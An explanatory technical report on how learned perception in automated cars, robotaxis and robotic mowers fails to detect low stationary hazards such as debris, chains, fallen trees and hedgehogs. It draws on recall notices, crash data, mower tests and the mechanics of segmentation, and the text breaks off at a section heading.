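# How learned perception in autonomous vehicles and robots misses low stationary hazards, and how safety cases should test for it

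## What a low stationary hazard is and how a machine decides the ground is clear

Automated cars and mobile robots use learned perception, which is software trained on examples to turn data from cameras and other sensors into a description of their surroundings. Part of that description is free space, the area the system judges safe to drive through. Low stationary hazards, such as a lost load, a log, a dead animal or a slack chain, are unlike most things a car has to avoid, which are tall and in many cases moving. The system sometimes includes such a hazard in the free space even though the sensors recorded it. The vehicle then hits it without braking, or brakes too late.

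Human drivers also hit low stationary hazards. *Mono Video-Based AI Corridor for Model-Free Detection of Collision-Relevant Obstacles* (Michalke, Kaddar and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than 200,000 accidents from road debris in the United States between 2011 and 2014. For Germany, it gives about 4,500 cases in 2021, or 1.5% of all accidents with personal injuries.

### The hazard and its hard cases

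A low stationary hazard is a motionless object that sits on or just above the ground, is low enough for the perception system to confuse it with the ground, and would cause harm if the vehicle hit it or ran over it. Whether an object qualifies depends on its height, the area of ground it covers, the gap beneath it, the vehicle's ground clearance, and what happens on contact.

A brick lying flat on the road counts as a low stationary hazard, even though it is only about 6 cm high and most cars' underbodies would clear it easily. It can still burst a tyre if a wheel hits it at speed, and a slight change in steering can determine whether it passes under a wheel or between the wheels.

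A flat plastic bag is not a hazard, because running over it harms nobody. Braking or swerving for something harmless like this is a false stop, which is itself risky on a busy road. *Perception component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, excludes plastic bags and newspapers from the obstacles a vehicle must avoid, but lists cardboard, oil drums, trash cans and wood as road debris. Telling harmless objects from hazards is difficult because a bag with a brick inside looks much like an empty one.

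A person lying on the road is perhaps 25 cm high, and a collision would harm the person with little damage to the vehicle. A definition of a hazard based only on damage to the vehicle would allow a truck with high clearance to drive over them. The label set in ROS's *ObjectClassification*, a message format for robot software, shows how easily a definition can leave out harm to the person. Its HAZARD label is for objects "that can cause danger to autonomous driving". Pedestrians have a separate label, but it protects someone lying down only if the detector recognises the shape as a person.

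This report includes chains at bumper height, although they only loosely fit the description "just above the ground", because they are a few centimetres thick and nearly everything a sensor measures around and beneath them is empty road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled software over the risk of collisions with chains and gates, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

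A pothole can wreck a wheel, but it falls outside the definition because it is a missing piece of ground. Finding one means looking for surfaces below the expected level, and software may treat potholes differently from low stationary hazards. Under the rules in Autoware's *Scan Ground Filter*, a lidar point is classified as out of range, neither ground nor obstacle, if it lies at a steep enough downward angle from the preceding ground.

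The height at which an object becomes a hazard depends on the vehicle. *Lost and Found*, a 2016 paper by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues that introduced a set of road images with lost cargo, treats objects lower than 5 cm as non-hazardous, including a flat piece of wood. That seems reasonable for a car, but the same piece of wood could strand a delivery robot with 3 cm of clearance.

### How far away the system has to see it

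A vehicle can avoid a hazard by braking alone only if it detects the hazard at or beyond its stopping distance, d = v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. An object of height H at distance d is about f·H/d pixels tall in a camera image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 s throughout. It also assumes that the cars brake at 6 m/s² and have a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and that the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and has a wide-angle camera with a focal length of 600 pixels.

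| Vehicle | Speed | Delay + braking | Stopping distance | Hazard height | Height in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, motorway | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m + 75 m | 90 m | 10 cm | 2.2 pixels |
| Car, city | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 7 m + 16 m | 23 m | 10 cm | 8.7 pixels |
| Small robot | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m + 0.56 m | 1.3 m | 3 cm | 14 pixels |

Two pixels is very little, and even that figure depends on favourable assumptions. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the motorway car needs 165 m to stop, and at that distance the object shrinks to 1.2 pixels.

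The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires automated lane-keeping systems to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h, 110 m at 110 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h, based on a deceleration of 5 m/s². Interpolating to 30 m/s gives 106 m, close to the 105 m from the formula above at the same deceleration. However, the testing body verifies the range using a road user as the target, so a system could pass with a car or a motorcycle and still miss a brick at half the distance.

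Pinggera and colleagues reported that their stereo camera method found obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 m. At their focal length of 2,300 pixels, such an obstacle is just under 6 pixels tall. If only pixel height mattered, the same method would find a 10 cm object at about 40 m, which is ample in a city but less than half the distance needed in the motorway case. In 2023, Michalke and colleagues reported a 95% detection rate for previously unseen obstacles at up to 300 m, using a single camera. At 300 m, a 10 cm object would be less than one pixel tall with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so the 95% figure presumably comes from larger objects or a longer lens.

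The robot's camera has more than enough pixels to resolve a 3 cm hazard, but 3 cm is close to the error in the robot's estimate of where the floor is. If its tilt estimate is off by 1°, the floor 1.3 m ahead appears 2.3 cm too high or too low. A car looking 90 m ahead is even more sensitive, because an error of 0.1° shifts the estimated road surface by 16 cm, more than the height of the object. Many small robots also rely on a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane. If the lidar is mounted 20 cm above the floor, that plane passes over a 3 cm hazard at any distance.

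The speed in these calculations comes from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to operate, such as road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The claim that the vehicle can handle low hazards in those conditions belongs in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take a safety-case approach, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules called for a system to detect and respond to relevant objects but set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers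 would therefore have to decide how small an object the system must detect, and at what distance.

### From sensor data to a path

Autoware is a convenient example of software that processes sensor data, because its public documentation includes the default settings. Cameras provide images, and radar provides a list of reflecting objects. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a point cloud, which is a set of positions in space where the light hit something.

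Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes two routes that the lidar data take from there in version 2.0.0. On one route, a neural network, CenterPoint by default, detects objects in the point cloud. It gives each object a position, shape, class and score, and keeps those that score at least 0.35. It sorts the points into cells 32 cm wide, so a whole brick can fit inside one cell. CenterPoint covers 76.8 m ahead of the vehicle, which is less than the 90 m in the table. Two alternative models reach about 92 m and 122 m.

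The other route starts with a filter that estimates where the road surface lies and removes the points that belong to it. The software uses the remaining points, called the obstacle cloud, in two ways. It groups neighbouring points into clusters, which it treats as objects without needing the network to classify them. It also builds an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into small cells and gives Autoware's planner the probability that each cell holds an obstacle. Cells that the sensors cannot see count as unknown.

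A tracker then links detections over time, gives each object an identity and a velocity, and publishes the result ten times a second. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m between updates. A prediction stage adds the likely paths of moving objects, and the planner uses all of this to compute a trajectory with a speed at each point.

The system mostly treats ground as clear because no stage has reported an object, with little positive evidence that the road is empty. Marking grid cells that no sensor reached as "unknown" keeps them from being treated as clear, but it does not help with a brick that the lidar did hit. If the ground filter deletes the brick's points, the grid still has a measurement at that spot but no obstacle, so the cell will probably be marked free.

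Pinggera and colleagues wrote the same default into a formula. For each small patch of a stereo image their method fits two surfaces, one inclined roughly like a road and one roughly like the face of an obstacle, and compares how well each explains the pair of images I. It reports an obstacle only if

ln p(I | obstacle) − ln p(I | free space) > ln γ,

where γ is a threshold that the designer picks. Free space is the null hypothesis, in the statistician's sense: it stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. A patch in which a brick fills two rows of pixels offers little evidence either way. Where the image has too little texture, the method reports no decision at all.

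Michalke and colleagues use a network that marks the drivable part of the vehicle's own lane. An abrupt end to that corridor signals any kind of obstacle, so the designer doesn't have to list every object that might fall off a truck. The network must still detect that a few pixels are not road, and an earlier version missed a tree trunk.

Newer commercial systems separate the stages less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantic labels and embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning that encode whatever the network learned to extract. A second network turns these outputs into predictions and candidate trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. An obstacle missing from the list of objects may therefore still influence the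 path through the embeddings. But Waymo says the structured outputs, including objects, make validation possible, so a fallen log that the first network never listed as an object would presumably be missing from the check too.

### Four places to lose a hazard

The simplest way for a system to miss a low object is for no sensor to measure it, because later software cannot recover what was never recorded. Lidar beams leave at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. With beams 0.1° apart, the gap is 4 cm at 23 m and 16 cm at 90 m, so at motorway range a 10 cm object can lie between two beams. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives the minimum detectable height for a given distance, including for obstacles that do not touch the ground. A beam has to hit such an obstacle between its lower and upper edges, so a chain 3 cm thick can lie between beams even at 23 m. Radar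 offers limited help, as Michalke and colleagues describe it as good at detecting moving objects but very limited with stationary ones.

In the cases relevant here, the sensor more often does measure the hazard, but the software discards the measurement or labels it as ground. In Autoware's ground filter, the default height threshold is 0.2 m above the estimated ground line. The documented rule classes points below that threshold as ground even where the surface rises steeply, as on the front face of a brick. A person lying down would extend above the threshold by a few centimetres at most. Integrators can lower the threshold, but this causes more false stops. The filter can also undo a neural network's detection, because an optional validator removes any detected object that has no obstacle points left.

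An object that gets through all these steps can still be judged harmless. The car has to make this judgement, or it would brake for leaves, and the ROS label set has an OVER_DRIVABLE class for that purpose. But the judgement can be wrong even for large objects. In 2024 Waymo recalled software that could let a car hit a pole if, among other conditions, perception had given the pole a low "damage score", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*. A log would face the same kind of score, and its lower height would make it more likely to be rated harmless.

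The last possibility is that perception reports the hazard and the vehicle does not respond adequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo vehicles that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads. Autoware's planner can produce a similar result, according to its documentation. Its stop module places a stopping point in front of an obstacle and calculates the braking required to stop there. If the required braking exceeds a set limit, Autoware cancels the stop, because the module does not provide for sudden emergency braking.

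Perception misses a hazard when it does not report the hazard in time for the vehicle to avoid it. If a car needs 90 m to stop and perception first reports a log at 40 m, perception has missed the log, even though the planner is the component that failed to command a stop. If perception reports the log at 120 m and the planner ignores it, the failure is in planning. These failures are easy to confuse, so an investigator needs the time and distance of the first report as well as the planner's output.

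## What recorded collisions and field tests show

Manufacturers seldom publish when and at what distance their software first reported an object, so outsiders have to infer what went wrong from crash reports, recall notices, videos and a few controlled tests. In most recorded cases, at least two of four explanations remain possible: the sensors did not measure the object, the software discarded the measurement or mistook it for ground, the software wrongly judged the object harmless, or the vehicle responded poorly to a correct report.

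### Chains, gates and poles

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis, citing seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. In May 2025 Waymo filed recall 25E-034 for the software on 1,212 vehicles. It had already replaced that software across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo wrote that the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figures. The 11 December collision happened during the rollout, and Waymo did not state which version that car was running.

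Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the way the car responded to the detection. Taken literally, this means the car detected something, which would rule out a chain that fell between the lidar beams. But this is legal wording and may not be that precise. "Manner" could cover a chain that the software first reported at 3 m, or one that it recorded as a few stray points and dropped. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect. The recall therefore suggests a problem with the software more than the sensors, and leaves open whether perception or planning failed.

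The evidence that would settle the matter probably exists. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) covered 31 incidents, including the chain and gate collisions known at the time. For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for a short explanation of the car's decisions, video from at least the last 30 seconds, and a rendering of the planned path alongside it. If these did not explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of what perception and planning were doing. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. NHTSA also wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", but a chain that is obvious to the human eye may return only a few lidar points. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one over a utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving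 collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

Waymo explained the pole collision more exactly than the others. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The same failure could happen with a low object such as a log, although the pole was not low. The software had judged the pole harmless, but Waymo told NHTSA that such a collision also required three other conditions: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear of it. These conditions help explain how a wrong damage score can go unnoticed. A car could safely pass thousands of poles whose damage scores were too low because a mapped kerb or a parked van kept it away from them.

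Waymo's 2026 recalls concern larger hazards, and some disclose the cause more clearly than others. The flooded-lane recall, filed with NHTSA in May, clearly places the failure after perception. A recall over freeway construction zones followed a month later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that problem to the car wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. As with the chain recall, this leaves unclear whether the fault lay in perception, in later decisions, or in both. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways that November after further incursions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

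Tesla's robotaxis have hit chains too. In September 2025 a Model Y in Austin turned into a car park entrance and drove into a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026 another in Dallas did the same at 5 mph, with no passenger aboard. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's description of the Dallas object as "a thin metal chain that was blocking the entrance". A car at 5 mph needs only about 1.5 m to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance table, so detection range is unlikely to have been the problem. The turn may have mattered more, because a chain across an entrance comes into the forward view late. Tesla's accounts don't include what the cameras recorded or how the software interpreted it. Two near-identical collisions in a fleet with roughly 16 active cars in Austin and seven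 in Dallas suggest a recurring weakness, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many chained entrances the cars handled correctly.

Tesla's Smart Summon feature lets an owner call a car across a car park with a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) records 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, none with injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. After one car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, Tesla responded in February 2025 by upgrading the network that works out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. In November 2025 it added object detections from a separate neural network. Tesla presumably made these changes because it believed perception was at fault, which suggests that the cameras recorded the gate but the software failed to represent it.

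In two other Summon crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. These are the clearest public examples of sensors recording too little for the software to use, although the cars hit parked vehicles rather than low objects. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

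### Debris and fallen trees

At higher speeds, the same kind of failure does much more damage. In September 2025 two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States in a Model Y running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp lying on the motorway at roughly 75 mph. InsideEVs reported that the system neither braked nor swerved. Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* reported that the car briefly left the ground. The impact damaged the battery pack, suspension and sway bar, but hurt nobody. Repairs cost about $22,000, of which warranty covered about $18,000 because the car's logs showed a battery fault from before the crash.

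Carscoops put the speed at 76 mph and wrote that the two men had eight seconds of clear warning but did not react in time themselves. At that speed a car covers about 270 m in eight seconds and, on the same assumptions as before, needs about 113 m to stop. The car may not have been able to recognise the ramp 113 m away, because the ramp's height is unknown and an object that looks clear to someone who knows a collision is coming may be only a few pixels to the software. But late recognition does not explain why the car never slowed, since it could have braked from 76 to about 52 mph even if it had recognised the ramp only two seconds before impact.

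The cameras therefore probably recorded the ramp. The software may have mistaken it for road surface or for a flat object that was safe to drive over. Or it may have reported an obstacle, and the planner may have avoided braking hard on a motorway. The video isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it shows the road and the car's behaviour but not the software's internal output. Jalopnik adds that when the car-review company Edmunds tested the then latest version of FSD in a 2026 Model Y, the car would not avoid debris in the road and the tester had to steer around it. That makes the failure to avoid the ramp seem less like a freak event, but it doesn't show which part of the system failed.

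Reports from August 2026 are more informative because one driver repeated the approach. *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* (Williams) describes a video posted on 21 August in which a Tesla approaches a fallen tree at night and does not slow for a large mass of branches and leaves. The driver stopped the car manually. He said he returned to the spot three more times and got the same result each time. Another owner posted a video that appears to show a Tesla hitting a big log at 32 mph without stopping. Both said they were running FSD v14.1 Lite, a version for cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and cameras. Those cameras have 1.2 megapixels, compared with 5 on newer cars, so an object would appear about half as many pixels tall over the same field of view.

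The repeats help distinguish bad luck from a blind spot, a set of conditions that leads to frequent misses whenever it recurs, even when the object is in the sensor's view. Suppose FSD Lite missed one fallen tree in ten, purely at random. The chance of three misses in three further attempts would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and if it missed one in a hundred, the chance would be one in a million. The first failure is excluded because the driver would not have gone back without it. If instead the system missed this tree, on this road and in this light, 95% of the time, the chance of three more misses would be 86%.

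The outcome stayed the same across the approaches even though small details changed, such as the car's exact path and the noise in each image. The more likely causes are the tree, the darkness, the road, the software and the car, which did not change.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. People tend to post failures, and a driver whose car had braked on the second attempt might have posted nothing. With enough drivers experimenting, a one-in-a-thousand run of failures will occasionally occur. A dirty or badly calibrated camera could also have caused all four failures, which would be a fault in one car rather than a weakness of the software. The driver may have intervened before the car would have braked on its own. Four approaches to one tree in one set of conditions also don't show how often other FSD Lite cars meet such conditions, or what happens in daylight.

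Height alone is a poor explanation for why the system missed the tree, because a heap of branches stands well above the road. The software may have had no category for the shape and treated it as background, or the planner may have ignored an uncertain detection. The cameras may also have recorded almost nothing beyond the reach of the headlights, so that the tree became visible only late.

### Beneath the vehicle

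A Waymo drove over and killed KitKat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District, just before midnight on 27 October 2025. The car had stopped to pick up passengers, and Waymo first stated that the cat had "darted" under it as it pulled away. Surveillance footage obtained by Mission Local shows that he had been under the car, near the right front tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to coax him out. She stepped back, the car drove off within seconds, and its wheel caught the cat as he moved towards the pavement. Although he was moving when he was hit, he had been a low object in the path of a wheel for most of his time under the car.

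Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, attributed the cat's death to a lack of "object permanence", arguing that sensors cannot see anything beneath the car and that automated vehicles have no memory of what went there. Her first point describes an unseen zone rather than a blind spot, because better recognition of cats does not help if no sensor has the cat in view. Her second is too sweeping, since tracking software does remember objects between measurements. The important questions are how long the software keeps a tracked object once the measurements stop, and whether the car may set off while one is unaccounted for.

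Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat had sat in front of the Waymo for five to eight seconds before going underneath. If the car detected him there, its software failed by later discarding that information. He may instead have been too close to the bumper for any sensor to pick him up, in which case the software had no data about him to work with. The car's recordings would show which happened, but Waymo did not reply to Mission Local's request to see its onboard video.

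A far graver accident in the same city shows why the distinction matters. On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and Cruise published the results in January 2024.

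Exponent found that the software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over instead of staying where it was. The woman was largely hidden beneath the vehicle, but a side camera captured her feet and lower legs, and the software did not correctly classify or track her. The unseen zone was therefore only part of the cause. The public record supports a perception error in the Cruise case, followed by a manoeuvre that made the error far worse. For KitKat, the record supports either an unseen zone or a perception error as the explanation.

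### Why crash reports give no miss rate

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 such crashes of light vehicles up to June 2025. In 144 of them, or 10%, the vehicle ran forwards into something without involving another driver, and 77% of those impacts were with stationary or other objects. The automated system was still driving at impact in 127 cases. The table gives the contributing factors closest to low stationary hazards, with approximate counts calculated from the percentages.

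| Contributing factor | No safety driver (106 crashes) | Safety driver aboard (21 crashes) | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 17% | 33% | 25 |
| Speed bump or other impact to the underside | 13% | 19% | 18 |
| Chains, cables and ropes | 12% | 10% | 15 |
| Automatic gate arms | 10% | 0% | 11 |
| Animals | 9% | 14% | 13 |

Debris and chains make up about 40 of the 127 crashes, close to a third. In one crash, a piece of debris lodged in a wheel well, ignited as the car drove on, and set the wheel well on fire. Debris accounts for a larger share of crashes when a safety driver was aboard, but this is based on seven cases, too few to show that human supervision makes any difference. Some of the animals were presumably running rather than lying still.

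Espeland states that the figures support no safety claims, and they certainly do not show how often automated cars miss debris. A miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of encounters, where an encounter is one approach to one hazard, however long it lasts. The number of reported crashes, C, depends on more than that:

C = N · [m · h + (1 − m) · r]

N is the number of encounters and m is the miss rate. The chance that a miss leads to a reported crash is h, and r is the chance of a reported crash when perception detects the object but the car hits it anyway. The regulator sees only C. Suppose, for illustration, that one miss in ten produces a reported crash and that r is zero. Forty crashes then imply 400 misses, but the crash reports don't show whether the cars missed 10% of 4,000 such hazards or 0.1% of 400,000.

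The value of h also varies by object. A car that fails to stop for a chain across an entrance will almost certainly hit it, whereas a brick may pass between the wheels and leave no trace. Crash reports therefore probably overrepresent chains relative to bricks, even if perception misses both equally often. Estimates of debris accidents among human drivers have the same limitation, since nobody counts the debris that drivers avoid.

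Miles driven and trip counts are poor measures of how often vehicles encounter low stationary hazards. NHTSA noted that a fraction of 1% of millions of Summon sessions ended in an incident, but most sessions presumably involved no gate or bollard. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them with Waymos. That total covers crashes of every kind, including those that other drivers caused, and it depends on how much each company drives. In Espeland's data, the yearly count rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, which she links to the increase in miles driven.

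Even the crash count is uncertain, because readers need a report's written account to tell what kind of event it describes. Tesla withheld those accounts from the public until May 2026. Their release revealed the Austin chain and an October 2025 collision in which a robotaxi clipped the hitch of a dump trailer that was sticking out into the street, according to Electrek. In a Houston crash, also in May 2026, a remote operator was steering a Model Y at 2 mph when it hit a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope. Without the written account, that crash would look like a clear case of the perception system missing a low hazard.

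Newer reports should be read with the same care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a Tesla robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026 with two riders aboard, one of whom reported seeking medical care. A category such as "impact to the underside" can include both potholes and objects lying on the road. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla passed the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, so the crash cannot yet be counted as a perception failure of any kind.

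### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Controlled tests avoid the problem of not knowing how many encounters took place, because the experimenter sets the number. The most thorough published example for mobile robots is *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021), which tested 18 models of robotic lawn mower on dead hedgehogs from Danish rehabilitation centres. Each model approached four hedgehogs, from juveniles under 200 g to large adults, and each hedgehog lay or stood in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. In most of them the mower started 3 m away, far enough to reach full speed with its blades turning, and headed straight for the animal.

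None of the mowers, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, changed course before touching a hedgehog, so the miss rate was 100% by the definition used for cars. Many mowers nudged or flipped the body, detected the contact and turned away. Others drove over it, causing injuries that ranged from clipped spines to disembowelment. No model detected juveniles under 200 g even by touch, although some of these juveniles were small enough to pass under the blades without visible injury.

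The mowers that sense obstacles only through a bump or a rise in motor current could not detect the hedgehog from a distance. The results for mowers with cameras or ultrasonic sensors are harder to interpret. Their sensors may have recorded the animal and the software ignored it, or the sensors may have pointed over it. Rasmussen and colleagues could not tell which, because they observed only the mowers' behavior and had no access to their internal data.

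*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports a second round of tests, with 19 mower models. The team used young independent hedgehogs of 250 to 600 g in six positions, mostly in a test hall on a coconut mat. This time one mower turned away before contact, but it drove over the hedgehog when the team repeated the test. They suspected that on the first run it had reacted to something larger in the background, perhaps the camera filming the test. A machine can behave correctly in response to the wrong object, and testers can detect this only by repeating the test or checking the machine's internal output.

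The second study also weakened one finding of the first. In 2021, pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive were all associated with significantly less damage, but that analysis pooled the tests and treated them as independent, although each model contributed 12. When the team analysed 147 tests from 2023, allowing for differences between models and for the height of the hedgehog, they found no clear effect of any technical feature. The risk of injury did depend on height, rising up to about 7 cm and then falling. Presumably the lowest animals fit under the blades, while the tallest meet the front of the machine and trigger its contact sensing.

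From these results, Rasmussen and colleagues designed a standard mower test with two hedgehog crash-test dummies, one 7 cm high and one at least 10 cm. Each dummy undergoes 60 trials, 20 in each of three positions. They chose that number after simulations showed that estimates of injury risk gained little precision beyond about 50 trials. The plan is for manufacturers and test institutes to be able to print the dummies themselves. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the test, Rasmussen said it would let manufacturers check that a mower was "hedgehog friendly" before selling it. The team hoped the European safety standard for mowers would adopt the test, but wrote that the protocol and the dummies' match to real hedgehogs still needed validation.

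None of the 19 models in the second study had a camera, so its results do not carry over to mowers that rely on learned perception. Testers could run the proposed test unchanged on such mowers, but it would measure injury rather than perception. A mower fails if it injures the dummy in even one trial. It earns the "safe" label if it never does worse than nudge the dummy or flip it over, which it can do without ever detecting a hedgehog before touching it.

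## Why a learned detector labels an obstacle as road

The hedgehog tests, like most of the crash reports, showed that machines failed to react but not why. One possible cause is that the software labels the obstacle's pixels as road. This is easier to study because it requires only recorded camera images and a copy of the software.

The usual technique is semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives every pixel one class from a fixed list. Much of the research uses Cityscapes, a set of street images with 2,975 training images and 19 classes, including road, car, person and vegetation. The list has no class for bricks or mattresses, so the network must label them as something else, such as road. If later software treats every road pixel as free space, it will miss any obstacle labeled as road.

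### How the label goes wrong

For each pixel, the network computes a score z_k, or logit, for every class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probabilities add up to 1 across the 19 classes, so the network cannot output "none of these". A grey mattress lying flat looks more like road than like a bus or the sky, and road can get the highest probability because every other class fits worse. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) shows a street scene in which an ordinary segmentation network overlooks the obstacles in this way.

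Adding objects to the list would help only with those objects, and the network would also need examples of them, which are rare. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual situations in 11 categories, including road debris. Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% across all categories. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a network that gets only debris wrong still has an average error close to zero.

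Rarity also builds in an expectation that whatever lies ahead is road. Bayes' rule shows how strong this can be for image data x:

ln [P(road | x) / P(obstacle | x)] = ln [p(x | road) / p(x | obstacle)] + ln [P(road) / P(obstacle)].

Suppose one training pixel in 10,000 in the lane ahead belonged to an obstacle. The image data would then have to be about 10,000 times more probable for an obstacle than for road before "obstacle" became the likelier label. A network doesn't calculate these probabilities separately, but training on such frequencies pushes its outputs in the same direction. The rarity of obstacles therefore acts like the threshold γ in Pinggera and colleagues' stereo method, although no designer chose it. A crate in daylight easily provides enough evidence to exceed this threshold, but an obstacle that appears as two rows of greyish pixels may not.

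Small objects also lose detail inside the network. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested image-based methods that work with features at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. The 10 cm object from the stopping-distance table is 8.7 pixels tall at 23 m, which is about one feature-map cell at the finest of these scales and a quarter of a cell at the coarsest. At 90 m it is a quarter of a cell tall even at the finest scale, and its features mix with those of the surrounding road.

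Some systems shrink the image before the network receives it. Xu and colleagues' baseline driving model packs the views from eight cameras into one image of 768 × 768 pixels. That leaves about 74,000 pixels per camera, as many as in a 270 × 270 image. This is a deliberately simple research model, and Waymo's taxis presumably keep far more detail.

Low contrast makes a small object even harder to detect. If the object differs from the road by a brightness c, and each pixel has independent noise σ, the signal-to-noise ratio over n pixels is c√n/σ. An object 10 cm high and 20 cm wide covers about 10 pixels at 90 m, so if c equals σ, the ratio is about 3. At 45 m the object covers 40 pixels and the ratio is about 6. Detection is harder on real asphalt, because cracks and repairs form patches of their own. A network that has learned from shadows and wet surfaces to label dark patches as road may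 also label a dark tyre as road.

There is little evidence on how contrast affects detection. Rai and colleagues noticed more false detections in a night-time example but did not measure how detection varies with contrast against asphalt or with wetness. Some obstacle benchmarks include darkness and bad weather, but a single overall score doesn't show how much either contributes to the misses.

### Unknown objects and familiar objects that look like road

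A mattress is an unknown object to a network trained on Cityscapes because the dataset has no class for it. The network's output may still differ between the mattress and real road, for example if it gives the mattress pixels a road probability of only 0.6, and other software can use that difference to flag them.

A network can label a person as road even when "person" is one of its classes. Someone in dark clothes lying on wet asphalt may look so much like road that the network gives "road" a probability of 0.99. Adding classes would not help, and neither would a method that flags uncertain predictions. The network needs training images of people lying down, a clearer image, or evidence other than appearance.

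A familiar object can also have the right label but be a hazard because of where it is. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which belongs to the known class "vegetation" and is an obstacle only because it lies across the road. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) makes the same point about a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. In such cases, later software has to recognise that vegetation in the lane means the lane is blocked.

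Yan and Elger follow the common convention of counting an object as anomalous only if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. A dog on the road is therefore an anomaly, but a person lying there is not, so a high score on a benchmark that uses this convention is not evidence that a system would notice the person.

### From softmax confidence to masks and video

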